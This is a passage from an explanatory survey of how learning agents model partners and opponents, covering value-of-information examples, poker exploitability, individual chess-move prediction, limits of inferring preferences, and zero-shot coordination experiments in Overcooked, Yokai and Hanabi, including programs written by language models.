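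Knowledge can also be explicit or implicit. One program might store the estimate "Bob goes left 80 per cent of the time" and use it to calculate a reply. The copier from the first section stores only Bob's last door, yet it plays as if he will repeat himself. Dafoe and colleagues count both as *understanding*. They define this as adequately taking into account predictions of the consequences of actions or of another agent's behaviour, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. The predictions can be implicit in a strategy that evolution or trial-and-error training has adapted to other agents.

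One example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and so may lead the partner to reciprocate. It punishes defection, which deters further defection, and it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does, which lets the two recover from a mistake. Each behavior suits partners who respond to incentives, whether a game theorist chose the strategy for that reason or it survived a process of selection.

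By this definition, a learner that adapts "without modelling" usually does have a model. Changing its partner can reveal the model. The copier does very well with a Bob who never changes doors and very badly with one who alternates, so its design includes an assumption about Bob. A player who tosses a coin each round does equally well with both and has no model of him.

The definition is so broad that "successful learners have partner models" is nearly true by definition, and it implies nothing about where the model came from. The *good regulator theorem* from control theory has similar limits. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), the theorem holds that the simplest of the best possible controllers of a system must mirror that system's structure. It applies only to optimal control, so a controller that is just good enough may not need such a model.

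The form of the knowledge still matters in practice. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that experience alone can sustain cooperation, as when a sports team learns to coordinate through long practice. Adopting an untried arrangement often takes explicit reasoning about how others would respond, and an error in the model of their responses can then mislead everyone.

### The value of knowing Bob

A learner that knows Bob's strategy can play the best response from the first round. One that doesn't know it must choose a single strategy for every Bob it might meet, although that strategy can adapt during the game. The value of knowing the partner is the difference between the two expected payoffs:

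Σ P(*b*) max U(*a*, *b*) − max Σ P(*b*) U(*a*, *b*).

Here P(*b*) is the probability that Bob follows strategy *b*, and U(*a*, *b*) is the learner's expected total payoff when it follows strategy *a*. The sums run over Bob's possible strategies, and each maximum is over the learner's. In the first term the learner can choose a different *a* for each *b*, while in the second it must choose one *a* for all of them. The value is never negative, because a learner that knows *b* can always play as if it didn't. (Decision theorists call this quantity the *expected value of perfect information*.)

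Suppose there are ten doors, and Bob always picks the same one, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. The learner gets a point each round it picks Bob's door, and sees only whether it matched him. Its best strategy is to try a new door after each miss and stay after a match. It is equally likely to miss any number of times from zero to nine, or 4.5 times on average. Over ten rounds it therefore scores an average of 5.5 points, while a learner that already knows Bob's door scores ten.

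Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that finds the door by trial and error scores 995.5 points on average, and one that already knows the door scores 1,000. Knowing the door is still worth 4.5 points, but that is less than half a per cent of the total. In a one-round game, it is worth only 0.9 of a point but raises the expected score tenfold.

Even trial and error depends on the general knowledge that Bob doesn't change doors. If all his strategies were equally likely, every learner would match him in a tenth of the rounds on average. A learner might also have more specific knowledge, such as the custom in Bob's town, without knowing Bob's own habit. Suppose 90 per cent of the town uses door seven, and the rest are spread evenly over the other doors. A learner that tries door seven first misses an average of 0.5 rounds.

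| What the learner knows in advance | Score in 10 rounds | Score in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all of Bob's strategies are equally likely) | 1 | 100 |
| Bob always picks the same door | 5.5 | 995.5 |
| That, and his town's custom | 9.5 | 999.5 |
| Bob's own door | 10 | 1,000 |

A designer who knows only that people stick to their doors has grounds to expect 5.5 points instead of one. This bears on the third step of the argument, that a learner with no knowledge of particular partners has no grounds to expect better than average results. In the long game, knowing that people stick to their doors provides more than 99 per cent of the possible gain. The fourth step fails on its strong reading but holds on its weak reading, since only knowledge of Bob's own door guarantees all ten points. In the short game, knowing the town adds four points, and knowing Bob adds only another half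 a point.

These proportions depend on the numbers in the example. If the learner could see which door Bob picked, it would find out in one round and average 9.1 points without advance knowledge. With more doors, the search takes longer. If Bob cooperates only with people who enter a fixed six-digit code, trial and error fails almost 500,000 times on average, so knowing an arbitrary convention can be worth a great deal. The gap also doesn't shrink over time if an early mistake is irreversible, as with grim-trigger partners.

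The formula assumes that the knowledge is correct. Suppose someone wrongly tells the learner that Bob uses door seven. A learner that tries door seven first and then moves on will miss five times on average instead of 4.5, so the false tip lowers its score by half a point. A learner that is certain of the tip stays at door seven and scores nothing.

### What a wrong model costs in poker

Unlike Bob, who had nothing to gain from the false tip, an opponent gains from a learner's false beliefs and may try to create them. For this reason, poker researchers have closely studied how much a player can lose by relying on a wrong model of an opponent.

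At the end of a hand, the pot holds 100 chips. Bob has either a winning card or a losing card, with even odds, and the learner can't see which. Bob always bets 100 chips with a winning card and sometimes bluffs by betting 100 with a losing one. When he bets, the learner can fold and get nothing, or call, which loses 100 chips against a winning card and gains 200 against a bluff. When he doesn't bet, the learner takes the pot.

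A learner that plays its Nash equilibrium strategy, calling half the time, expects 25 chips however often Bob bluffs. Now suppose it models Bob as bluffing with 80 per cent of his losing cards.

| How often the learner calls | Expected chips if the model is right | Expected chips if Bob never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 25 | 25 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| Always | 40 | 0 |

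Always calling is the best response to the model. It gains 15 chips if the model is right and loses 25 if Bob never bluffs. A strategy's *exploitability* is the most it can lose compared with the equilibrium. *StratFormer* (2026), which tests agents on poker with a six-card deck, warns more generally that a best response can become highly exploitable when the opponent model is wrong.

The learner can limit the risk by playing a *restricted Nash response*, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007. To find it, the learner solves a modified game in which Bob must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as he likes. If *p* is 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1, it is the best response to the model. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) interprets *p* as the learner's confidence in its model.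 For any *p*, no other strategy can win more if the model is right without also risking more.

In the bluffing example, the learner should call half the time if *p* is below 5/8 and always if it is above. In games with more options, a compromise between two such strategies can be useful. Suppose the learner models Bob in rock-paper-scissors as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win adds a point and a loss subtracts one.

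| Confidence *p* | Restricted Nash response | Gain per round if the model is right | Largest expected loss per round if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle response offers two-thirds of the possible gain at one-third of the risk. Poker involves many decisions with different thresholds, so a player can become bolder in stages as evidence about the opponent builds up.

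Recent agents try to do this within a match. The one in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) keeps a running count of an unknown opponent's actions and rebuilds its model of the opponent from the counts after every hand. It then plays a restricted response to the model, and its confidence determines the restriction. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that learns to exploit weak play. In two small poker games, it earned more than a baseline agent against every weak opponent. In the larger game, it lost only narrowly to an equilibrium strategy. An agent can therefore learn to exploit opponents without giving up much of its basic strength.

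The safe option in these games requires no knowledge of the opponent. Cooperative games have no comparable fallback. In the door game, the security level is only half of what two players would earn by coordinating.

### How much individuals differ at chess

The ten-door example used an assumed value for how much knowing an individual's habits adds to general knowledge. Chess researchers can measure this, because websites publish a great many games between people. *Maia* is a family of programs that predict the move a person will make instead of looking for the best move. The newest version, Maia-3, appears in *Chessformer* (2026) and uses both players' ratings. A rating is knowledge about a type of player, since thousands of people share it.

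McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, adapted an early version of Maia to 400 individual players by continuing its training on each player's own games. On average, the personal models predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more moves correctly than the best general model for each player. The gain depended heavily on the amount of data:

| Games by the player | General model's accuracy | Personal model's accuracy |
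|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Personal training on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns in such a small sample. But the models did capture differences between players. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the researchers could identify the player 98 per cent of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best.

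Few people have played enough games for this method. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours, and that less than 1 per cent of players on the chess site Lichess have played that many. Their system needs about 20 games. It first learns to imitate a varied set of players with long records, called *prototypes*. It then identifies the prototypes a new player most resembles, starts from a blend of them, and adjusts the blend to fit the new player's moves.

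With 20 games, this system predicted 53.2 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 51.5 per cent for the general model it started from. It reached 52.5 per cent when it started from the player's rating instead of similar prototypes. The blend of prototypes predicted only 51.7 per cent of moves before any adjustment, so knowing the type mainly helped the system learn about the individual faster. The first 20 games added about 1.8 percentage points, and the next 480 added only 0.4.

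*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) treats individuals as different mixtures of shared skills. One model covers 47,864 chess players and describes each with a list of 256 numbers. Adding a new player takes only 100 games and leaves the shared skills unchanged. If people differ mostly in how they combine shared skills, knowledge of one person consists largely of knowledge of people in general, plus a short description of that person's mixture.

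Knowing the individual can add less to predictions when the general model is better. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) combined Maia-3 with a chess engine that evaluates the moves a person might consider. For fast games by players rated above 3000, the combination raised the accuracy of move predictions from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Information about which player was moving added another 0.2 percentage points. Players this strong often find the best move, so chess knowledge helps predict their moves more than information about their habits does.

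Knowing a player's identity improved predictions more for weaker players, who choose among a wider range of plausible moves. Carlson measured this with the *log loss*, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the moves people actually make. Knowing the player reduced it by 1.4 per cent for players rated 1000 to 1250, but only by 0.3 per cent for those rated 2250 to 2500. For a player new to the system, a personal description fitted to ten moves made predictions worse than using no description. It took about 60 moves, or two games, for the description to do as well as none. Personal style also seemed to disappear under time pressure. When players had less than ten seconds left, the personal models did slightly worse than the generic one.

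These studies measure how much there is to learn about individuals, but how much that knowledge helps depends on the game. A chess player who knew the best move in every position would gain little from knowing an opponent's habits. In the door game, each additional correct prediction earns a point, but a gain of two percentage points in accuracy would add only 0.2 points over ten rounds, and ten rounds may be too few to gather the data needed.

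### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

A learner may also want to know what Bob wants, since his goals could predict his behaviour in situations it has never seen. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers who each choose between problems C and D. One of them, Row, mainly wants to work together:

| Row's payoffs | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks C** | 1 | −0.1 |
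| **Row picks D** | 0 | 1 |

If Row thinks Column is equally likely to pick either problem, Row expects a payoff of 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so Row picks D. But Column prefers C whatever Row does, so Row works alone and gets nothing. If Row had known Column's preferences, Row would have picked C and received 1.

Inferring such preferences from behaviour alone turns out to be impossible without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a *reward function*, which specifies what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose Bob always goes left. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

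- Bob wants to be on the left and chooses well.
- Bob wants to avoid the left and always chooses the worst option for himself.
- Bob wants nothing in particular and goes left anyway.

Observing more of a person's behaviour can't settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and show that any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. The observer can therefore predict the person perfectly without knowing whether they are getting what they want.

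Favouring simple explanations, the usual remedy for a no free lunch result, can't distinguish what Bob wants from its exact opposite. The three explanations need little beyond a description of Bob's behaviour, so they are all about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length.

A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated than any of the three, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Such an account has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's results also depend on the choice of programming language, as Solomonoff's prior does.

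Brcic and Yampolskiy class this result separately from the NFL theorems, which concern *induction* by a learner that has seen too little to know which of many possibilities is true. The problem with preferences is *indistinguishability*, because the possibilities would look the same however much the learner saw.

This problem matters for a learner that is supposed to help its partner, like the surgeons' assistant, but not for one that only has to match Bob's door. If the assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

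People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. A designer could build such assumptions into a learner without knowing anything about Bob. But some may be specific to a culture. The paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An assistant may therefore need to know something about a group to understand what its members want, even if it can already predict what they will do.

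### Knowing two people but not the pair

Even good models of two people may not predict how they behave together. Their complete strategies would in principle determine everything that happens between them, but the models come from limited data, often on how each person behaved with somebody else.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with eight of the world's best chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna fitted a model of each player using only games against people outside the group. The models then played thousands of games against each other, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common.

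One method of modelling individuals reduced the average distance for the choice of opening from 0.55 to 0.44, but left the distance for wins, draws and losses at 0.16. Another method reduced the distance for wins, draws and losses slightly, to 0.15, and hardly affected the openings. The better opening predictions clearly contained some information about individuals, because giving the eight models the right names produced a closer match than any of the other 40,319 assignments. Much of the remaining distance comes from the small number of real games, which would produce a distance of about 0.32 for openings even with perfect models. The rest could reflect poor individual models or habits specific to a pair, and Hanna couldn't tell which.

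*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* proves a limit that better individual knowledge can't remove. The theorem concerns calibrated agents, whose probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose a doctor and a program each estimate the chance that a treatment will work for each of 50 patients.

The program gives each of the first 25 patients an 80 per cent chance that the treatment will work, and it works for 20 of them. The doctor gives five of these patients a 40 per cent chance, and the treatment works for two. The doctor gives the other 20 a 90 per cent chance, and it works for 18. For the next 25 patients, the doctor and the program swap roles. Both are perfectly calibrated. The table counts correct yes-or-no predictions under several rules.

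| Rule | First 25 patients | Next 25 patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| Follow the program | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| Follow whoever is more confident | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Average the two estimates | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Predict failure whenever the estimates are 80 and 40 | 21 | 21 | 42 |

Following the more confident adviser does worse than following either adviser alone. When one adviser gives 80 per cent and the other gives 40, the treatment works for only two patients in five, so the 80 per cent estimate is misleading in these cases. The last rule does better than both advisers because it uses this fact. With other patients, the treatment could usually work when the advisers give the same two estimates, and you couldn't tell the difference from each adviser's separate record.

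The proof generalises this construction. If a rule doesn't always follow the same agent, then for each agent there is some combination of estimates on which the rule overrules it. For each agent, one can then build a set of cases in which overruling it is a mistake and the rule does no better than any of the other agents. Combining these sets gives a situation in which the rule does worse than every agent. The theorem makes an exception for an agent who is completely certain, because no further information can change a calibrated certainty. A safe division of labour would therefore be for one party to decide and the other to step in only to correct obvious errors.

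Collaboration can also succeed if the agents make independent errors, or if there is data on how their judgements relate to each other and to the outcomes. For example, if jurors are each right more often than not and make their errors independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror. But nobody can generally ensure that a person and a program make independent errors, since both may rely on the same misleading evidence.

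That data is knowledge of a particular pair, as the fourth step of the argument requires, but the learner can gather it while making predictions. The theorem covers fixed rules that get no feedback. Suppose instead that a learner finds out afterwards whether each treatment worked, and uses exponential weights to choose between two rules for the conflicting estimates, "predict success" and "predict failure". If the proportions of patients stay the same, the better rule makes about 160 errors in 1,000 cases, and the learner is expected to make at most 19 more. Either adviser alone would make about 180. The learner is therefore guaranteed to do at least slightly better on average than either adviser without knowing anything about the pair in advance, but this guarantee holds only after about 1,000 patients.

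## Experiments with unfamiliar partners

The fourth step of the argument is that high performance requires knowledge of particular partners. Researchers can test this by building agents without such knowledge, pairing them with strangers and comparing the scores. Most of this work uses three cooperative games that are far more complicated than choosing a door.

### Three games

In *Overcooked*, two cooks share a kitchen. To make and deliver a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate, fill it and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and they try to deliver as many soups as they can in a fixed time. The layout of the kitchen determines how closely they have to work together. In Coordination Ring, both cooks walk around the same narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates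 them and neither can make a soup alone.

*Overcooked V2* hides part of the kitchen from each cook, changes the recipe at random and takes away 20 points for a wrong dish. It has three kinds of kitchen:

- In Demo Cook, one cook sees the recipe and can show it to the other by putting the first ingredient in their shared pot.
- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can pay five points to press a button that displays the recipe.
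- In the Test-time kitchens, the cook who sees the recipe has to improvise a signal, such as standing on the left or the right. The pair find out from their deliveries whether they understood each other.

*Yokai* is a card game in which players try to group face-down cards by colour, taking turns to look at cards and move them. They can't talk, so each player has to use the cards their partner moves to infer what that partner has seen.

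In *Hanabi*, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number.

### Why practice with a copy isn't enough

Suppose a program learns the door game by *self-play*, which means practising with a copy of itself. At first both copies pick at random. If they match on the left a little more often, each learns that going left scores better, and soon both always go left. Another training run might end on the right. Each finished program scores ten out of ten with its own copy. But if half the runs end on each side, two programs from different runs score ten half the time and zero otherwise, for an average of five. If a game involves five independent choices of this kind, two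 programs agree on all of them in only one pairing out of 32.

Researchers report both an agent's *self-play* score, which it gets with a copy of itself, and its *cross-play* score, which it gets with an agent produced independently. In Wide, one of the Test-time kitchens, self-play agents averaged 194 points with their copies and −30 with agents from other runs of the same training.

Zhang and Liang observed such conventions directly. Their self-play agents differed in which way they walked around Coordination Ring. When holding an onion in the bottom-left corner, some preferred to go up (clockwise), while others preferred to go right.

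### Early experiments

In 2012, Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy compared five learning algorithms by putting them together in teams across a wide range of repeated games, with every player adapting. They found no clear winner, and the ranking depended on whether they measured total payoff, fairness or how often the players reached an equilibrium. This result resembles an NFL theorem, but it is an observation about five algorithms whose designers had mostly expected them to play with copies of themselves.

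In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked as a test of cooperation with people. They trained a network on recorded games to imitate human players, then trained an agent to cooperate with that network. This agent generally did better with real people than self-play agents did. The recordings covered only 12 to 19 games per kitchen and came from different people than the agent later met, but they gave it some knowledge of how people in general play Overcooked.

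In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues showed that an agent could learn to cooperate with people without human data. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, first trains several agents by self-play and saves early and late versions of each. A new agent then practises with all of them, so it meets partners with different habits and levels of skill. When paired with people, it scored higher than both self-play agents and an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

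### Training across partners and kitchens

Fictitious co-play prepares an agent for new partners in a familiar kitchen. Zhang and Liang wanted an agent that could cope with a new partner in a new kitchen, so they trained theirs in many computer-generated kitchens, with the onions, pots and delivery points in different places. Its training partners were early, middle and late versions of six self-play agents.

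Zhang and Liang also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent could predict it well only by anticipating the partner. When they removed this prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell.

Zhang and Liang first tested the method on a foraging task similar to the door game. Two agents earn points only if both go to the same one of two locations and stay there. Agents trained with fixed locations failed when the locations moved, even if they had practised with varied partners. An agent trained by self-play with varied locations could handle new locations but did worse with new partners. With both a new partner and new locations, it scored about half as much as Zhang and Liang's agent.

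In Overcooked, the rival methods included fictitious co-play and two others that make the training partners more varied. Their agents had trained in each of the five standard test kitchens. Zhang and Liang's agent had not trained in any of them, but it had the highest average cross-play score. In 100 further kitchens new to every agent, the methods that train in a single kitchen failed, and Zhang and Liang's agent also beat the one trained by self-play across many kitchens.

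They then recruited 73 people online. Each person played with six agents, in random order, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, another standard kitchen. In both kitchens, people scored significantly more points with Zhang and Liang's agent than with any of the other five. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

None of the six agents had any information about the participants. The strong reading of the fourth step implies that such agents do no better than chance, so none of them should have reliably outperformed another. The experiment doesn't test the weak reading, because Zhang and Liang had no agent built for a particular participant to compare the six against.

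Zhang and Liang measured how much the members of each training population disagreed about what to do in the same situation. On a scale where 0 means they always agree, their own population scored 0.30, fictitious co-play's 0.31 and the most varied rival's 0.43. The more successful agent therefore did not simply have more varied partners. The variety of kitchens and the prediction task probably account for much of its advantage.

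The agent also came to represent its partner's skill without being instructed to. Zhang and Liang recorded its internal activity during games with early, middle and late versions of its partners. A simple classifier could identify the version from this activity, and became more accurate as the game went on. The same method found no such information in the agent trained only by self-play. With human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their self-reported experience with Overcooked.

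A classifier might pick up information that the agent never uses, so Zhang and Liang also looked at the agent's behaviour. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot has two onions, the right-hand pot has one, and the agent is holding another. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to drop the onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, apparently because the partner is likely to bring the next one. With an unskilled partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Across all five kitchens, the agent's choices in the same situation depended on the partner's skill more than chance would explain.

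The agent therefore learned about each partner during a game of only 200 steps, though mostly about the partner's general level of skill rather than its specific habits.

### Working out the partner's strategy

Other researchers build the partner model explicitly. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent called TALENTS, which works as follows:

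1. Record games between many trained agents.
2. Train a network to summarise a stretch of play as a short list of numbers, from which it can predict the player's next actions.
3. Group similar lists together, and treat each group as a type of partner.
4. Train one cooperating agent with simulated partners of every type, telling it which type it is playing with.
5. With a stranger, give each type a weight, lower the weights of types that predict the stranger's actions badly, and respond to the type with the highest weight.

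The last step uses a variant of exponential weights called *fixed share*. After each update, it takes a small part of the total weight and divides it equally among the types, so a type that seemed wrong earlier can regain weight quickly. The experiment tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. With ordinary exponential weights, the agent kept favoring its first estimate and scored lower in the second half.

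Fixed share is guaranteed to predict the partner nearly as well as the best sequence of types, provided that the best type doesn't change too often. This guarantee bounds a form of external regret, so it doesn't ensure a good team score when the partner reacts to what the agent does.

The researchers compared TALENTS with two other agents. GAMMA trains with simulated partners from a similar network but doesn't estimate the stranger's type. The other, a plain best-response agent, practises with the original population. The table shows average scores with twelve unfamiliar agents, each of which preferred certain kitchen tasks. All three methods started from a training population that also had task preferences.

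| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

Estimating the partner's type helped a lot in the first two kitchens. In Ring, TALENTS was only slightly ahead of the plain agent, although it won easily there with two other training populations. In Forced Coordination, the plain agent won with all three populations. The researchers think TALENTS practised too often with unskilled partners there. When one cook doesn't do their part, the pair can't deliver anything, so the agent gets few rewards to learn from. In an earlier account of the same project, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest that keeping to a precise role matters more in such a kitchen than adapting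 to many kinds of partner.

The project also had 119 people each play one four-minute game with each of the three agents. Across the three kitchens used in this part, including Forced Coordination, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the plain agent.

A correct estimate of the partner is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use a language model to choose their next task in Overcooked. In the Open kitchen, an existing agent of this kind correctly identified its partner's current task 78 per cent of the time. But in 41 per cent of the decisions where its estimate was right, it still chose or continued a task that didn't fit with its partner's,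 often the same one its partner was doing.

Goel and colleagues' own agent was no better at identifying tasks, but it abandoned its current plan when the partner did something unexpected. This cut the share of ill-fitting decisions to 20 per cent. With partners who preferred plating and washing up, the agent averaged 1,080 points without an estimate of the partner's task. The average rose to 1,190 when the language model's instructions included the estimate, to 1,405 when the agent used the estimate only to decide when to replan, and to 1,533 with both.

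The gains were not consistent. With one group of partners in the Ring kitchen, the version without an estimate had the highest average, though its scores varied widely. In Forced Coordination, none of the language-model agents averaged more than 45 points with any group. TALENTS and GAMMA, which had been trained extensively in these kitchens, did better in most settings. The language models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

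### Programs written by language models

Newer language models did far better when researchers asked them to write a program that plays the game than when they chose each move themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, a language model with ordinary programming tools had two hours to write a program for a given game. It had the rules and could test drafts by having them play with copies of themselves, but not with any other partner. The researchers instructed it to score well with independently written programs and to avoid private conventions. The finished program played without the language model's help.

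The researchers ran this process six times for each model, with differently worded instructions, and paired the resulting programs with each other. The table compares the programs' scores in *Overcooked V2* with those of earlier methods.

| Kitchen | Self-play agents with a copy | Self-play agents, cross-play | Best earlier method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra, cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play |
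|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In the Test-time Wide kitchen, the best earlier method, fictitious co-play, scored 23 points. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 231 points with their own copies and 218 with each other, a loss of about 6 per cent. Claude Opus 5's programs lost more, falling from 209 points with their own copies to 120 with each other.

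In Yokai with nine cards, ordinary self-play agents averaged 7.5 points with copies of themselves and 1.6 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.5 and 7.3. In a harder version, where players must remember the cards they have seen, earlier methods scored almost nothing. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 in cross-play, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games.

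Some of the programs learn about their partner during the game. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs for Test-time Wide starts with 17 possible explanations of what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing. It reweights them after deliveries and uses the weights to choose a dish. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs for Test-time Simple instead tests its own signals. It puts down a marker, checks which ingredient its partner adds to the pot, and later repeats the signals that worked. Both programs contain a small pool of guesses about an unfamiliar partner, like the pools of predictors in the door game.

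The language models in these experiments were already trained on a great deal of text about games, kitchens and what people mean by their actions, and two programs by the same model may agree because they draw on the same knowledge. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in one attempt, without any practice games, still scored higher in cross-play than the strongest earlier method in nine of ten test environments. Much of the programs' ability to cooperate must therefore have been in the model already. Smaller models had much less of this ability. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged only 4 points in Test-time Wide, even after practice.

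The models could also have read about the six test kitchens, so the researchers asked them to name and draw each one. Both Claude models in this test named all six, GPT-6 Astra named none, and no model drew any kitchen exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In one, self-play agents averaged 90 points with a copy of themselves and 31 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 74 with a copy and 66 in cross-play. Memory of the published kitchens therefore can't explain most of the success, although general knowledge still can.

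When the researchers asked the models only for the highest self-play score, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The same knowledge can therefore produce either private conventions or widely compatible behaviour, depending on what the designer asks for.

Programs written by different models also worked together. In every kitchen and version of Yokai tested, their scores with each other exceeded the best cross-play score of any earlier method. These pairings are closer to play between strangers, but the companies that make the models train them on much the same human writing, and all the programs followed equivalent instructions.

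### The conventions of a group

Hanabi provides partners from outside this circle. The H-Group, a community of players, has published conventions for interpreting hints. Under the basic conventions, players next discard their oldest card that no hint has touched. A hint that touches this card can mean "keep it", while most other hints mean "play this card". Someone who doesn't know the conventions can easily play a card they were supposed to keep, and in these experiments a pair that made too many mistakes scored zero.

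*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tests agents with a bot that follows these conventions and with two bots that learned from records of human games. The table shows average scores for two players.

| Agent | With a copy | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play that rewards varied choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
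| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, without the conventions | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, with the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

(Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a move without assuming that their partner follows a private code.)

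The second row shows that high cross-play scores between runs can be misleading. These agents scored nearly the maximum with agents from other runs of the same training, but only 4.4 with the H-Group bot. Their training led every run to compatible habits, which didn't help with a partner that followed different conventions. Such compatibility could also partly explain the high cross-play scores in Overcooked and Yokai.

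A written description of the conventions raised the score of Claude Fable 5.1's programs with the H-Group bot from 14.9 to 20.3. The bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself, so the programs came close to playing like a member of the group. The description also raised the score of GPT-6 Astra's programs from 12.1 to 20.0. With the bots trained on human games, it helped some models slightly and made others slightly worse, as you would expect if the description mainly covers one group's conventions.

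The researchers tested four models on the conventions without giving them the description. The models scored between 83 and 89 per cent on recalling the conventions and between 42 and 75 per cent on applying them to example situations. Training data about Hanabi may therefore explain part of the lead that the programs written without the description had over self-play agents. The description also stated that the partners would follow these conventions, which helps a player decide when to rely on them.

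A move called the *finesse* shows what the conventions add. Suppose no one has played the red 1 yet. Alice gives Cathy a hint about Cathy's red 2, which Cathy can't play yet. Bob infers that Alice sees a red 1 in his hand, so he plays that card without having received a hint about it. Cathy can then play her 2. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed this move on 32 per cent of the occasions when it was possible with the description of the conventions, and never without it.

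The hybrid method trains a neural network through long self-play and also rewards it for choosing the same actions as a program that follows these conventions. The network tracks a long history of hints better than the program does, and the program steers it towards the group's conventions instead of arbitrary ones. With two players, the hybrids scored higher with the H-Group bot than the bot scores with a copy of itself. The extra benefit disappeared in larger games. With five players, the hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 20.0 with the bot, while the programs themselves scored 20.9.

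These results support the fourth step when a group relies on arbitrary conventions. A very skilled player without the conventions scored about 4 points out of 25, and a short text about the group raised the score by several points even for a program that already cooperated fairly well. The method is still general, because nobody had to design an agent for the H-Group and the same procedure could use a description of another group's conventions. The partner was also a bot, and live players might notice a newcomer's confusion and adjust.

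### Several games with the same partner

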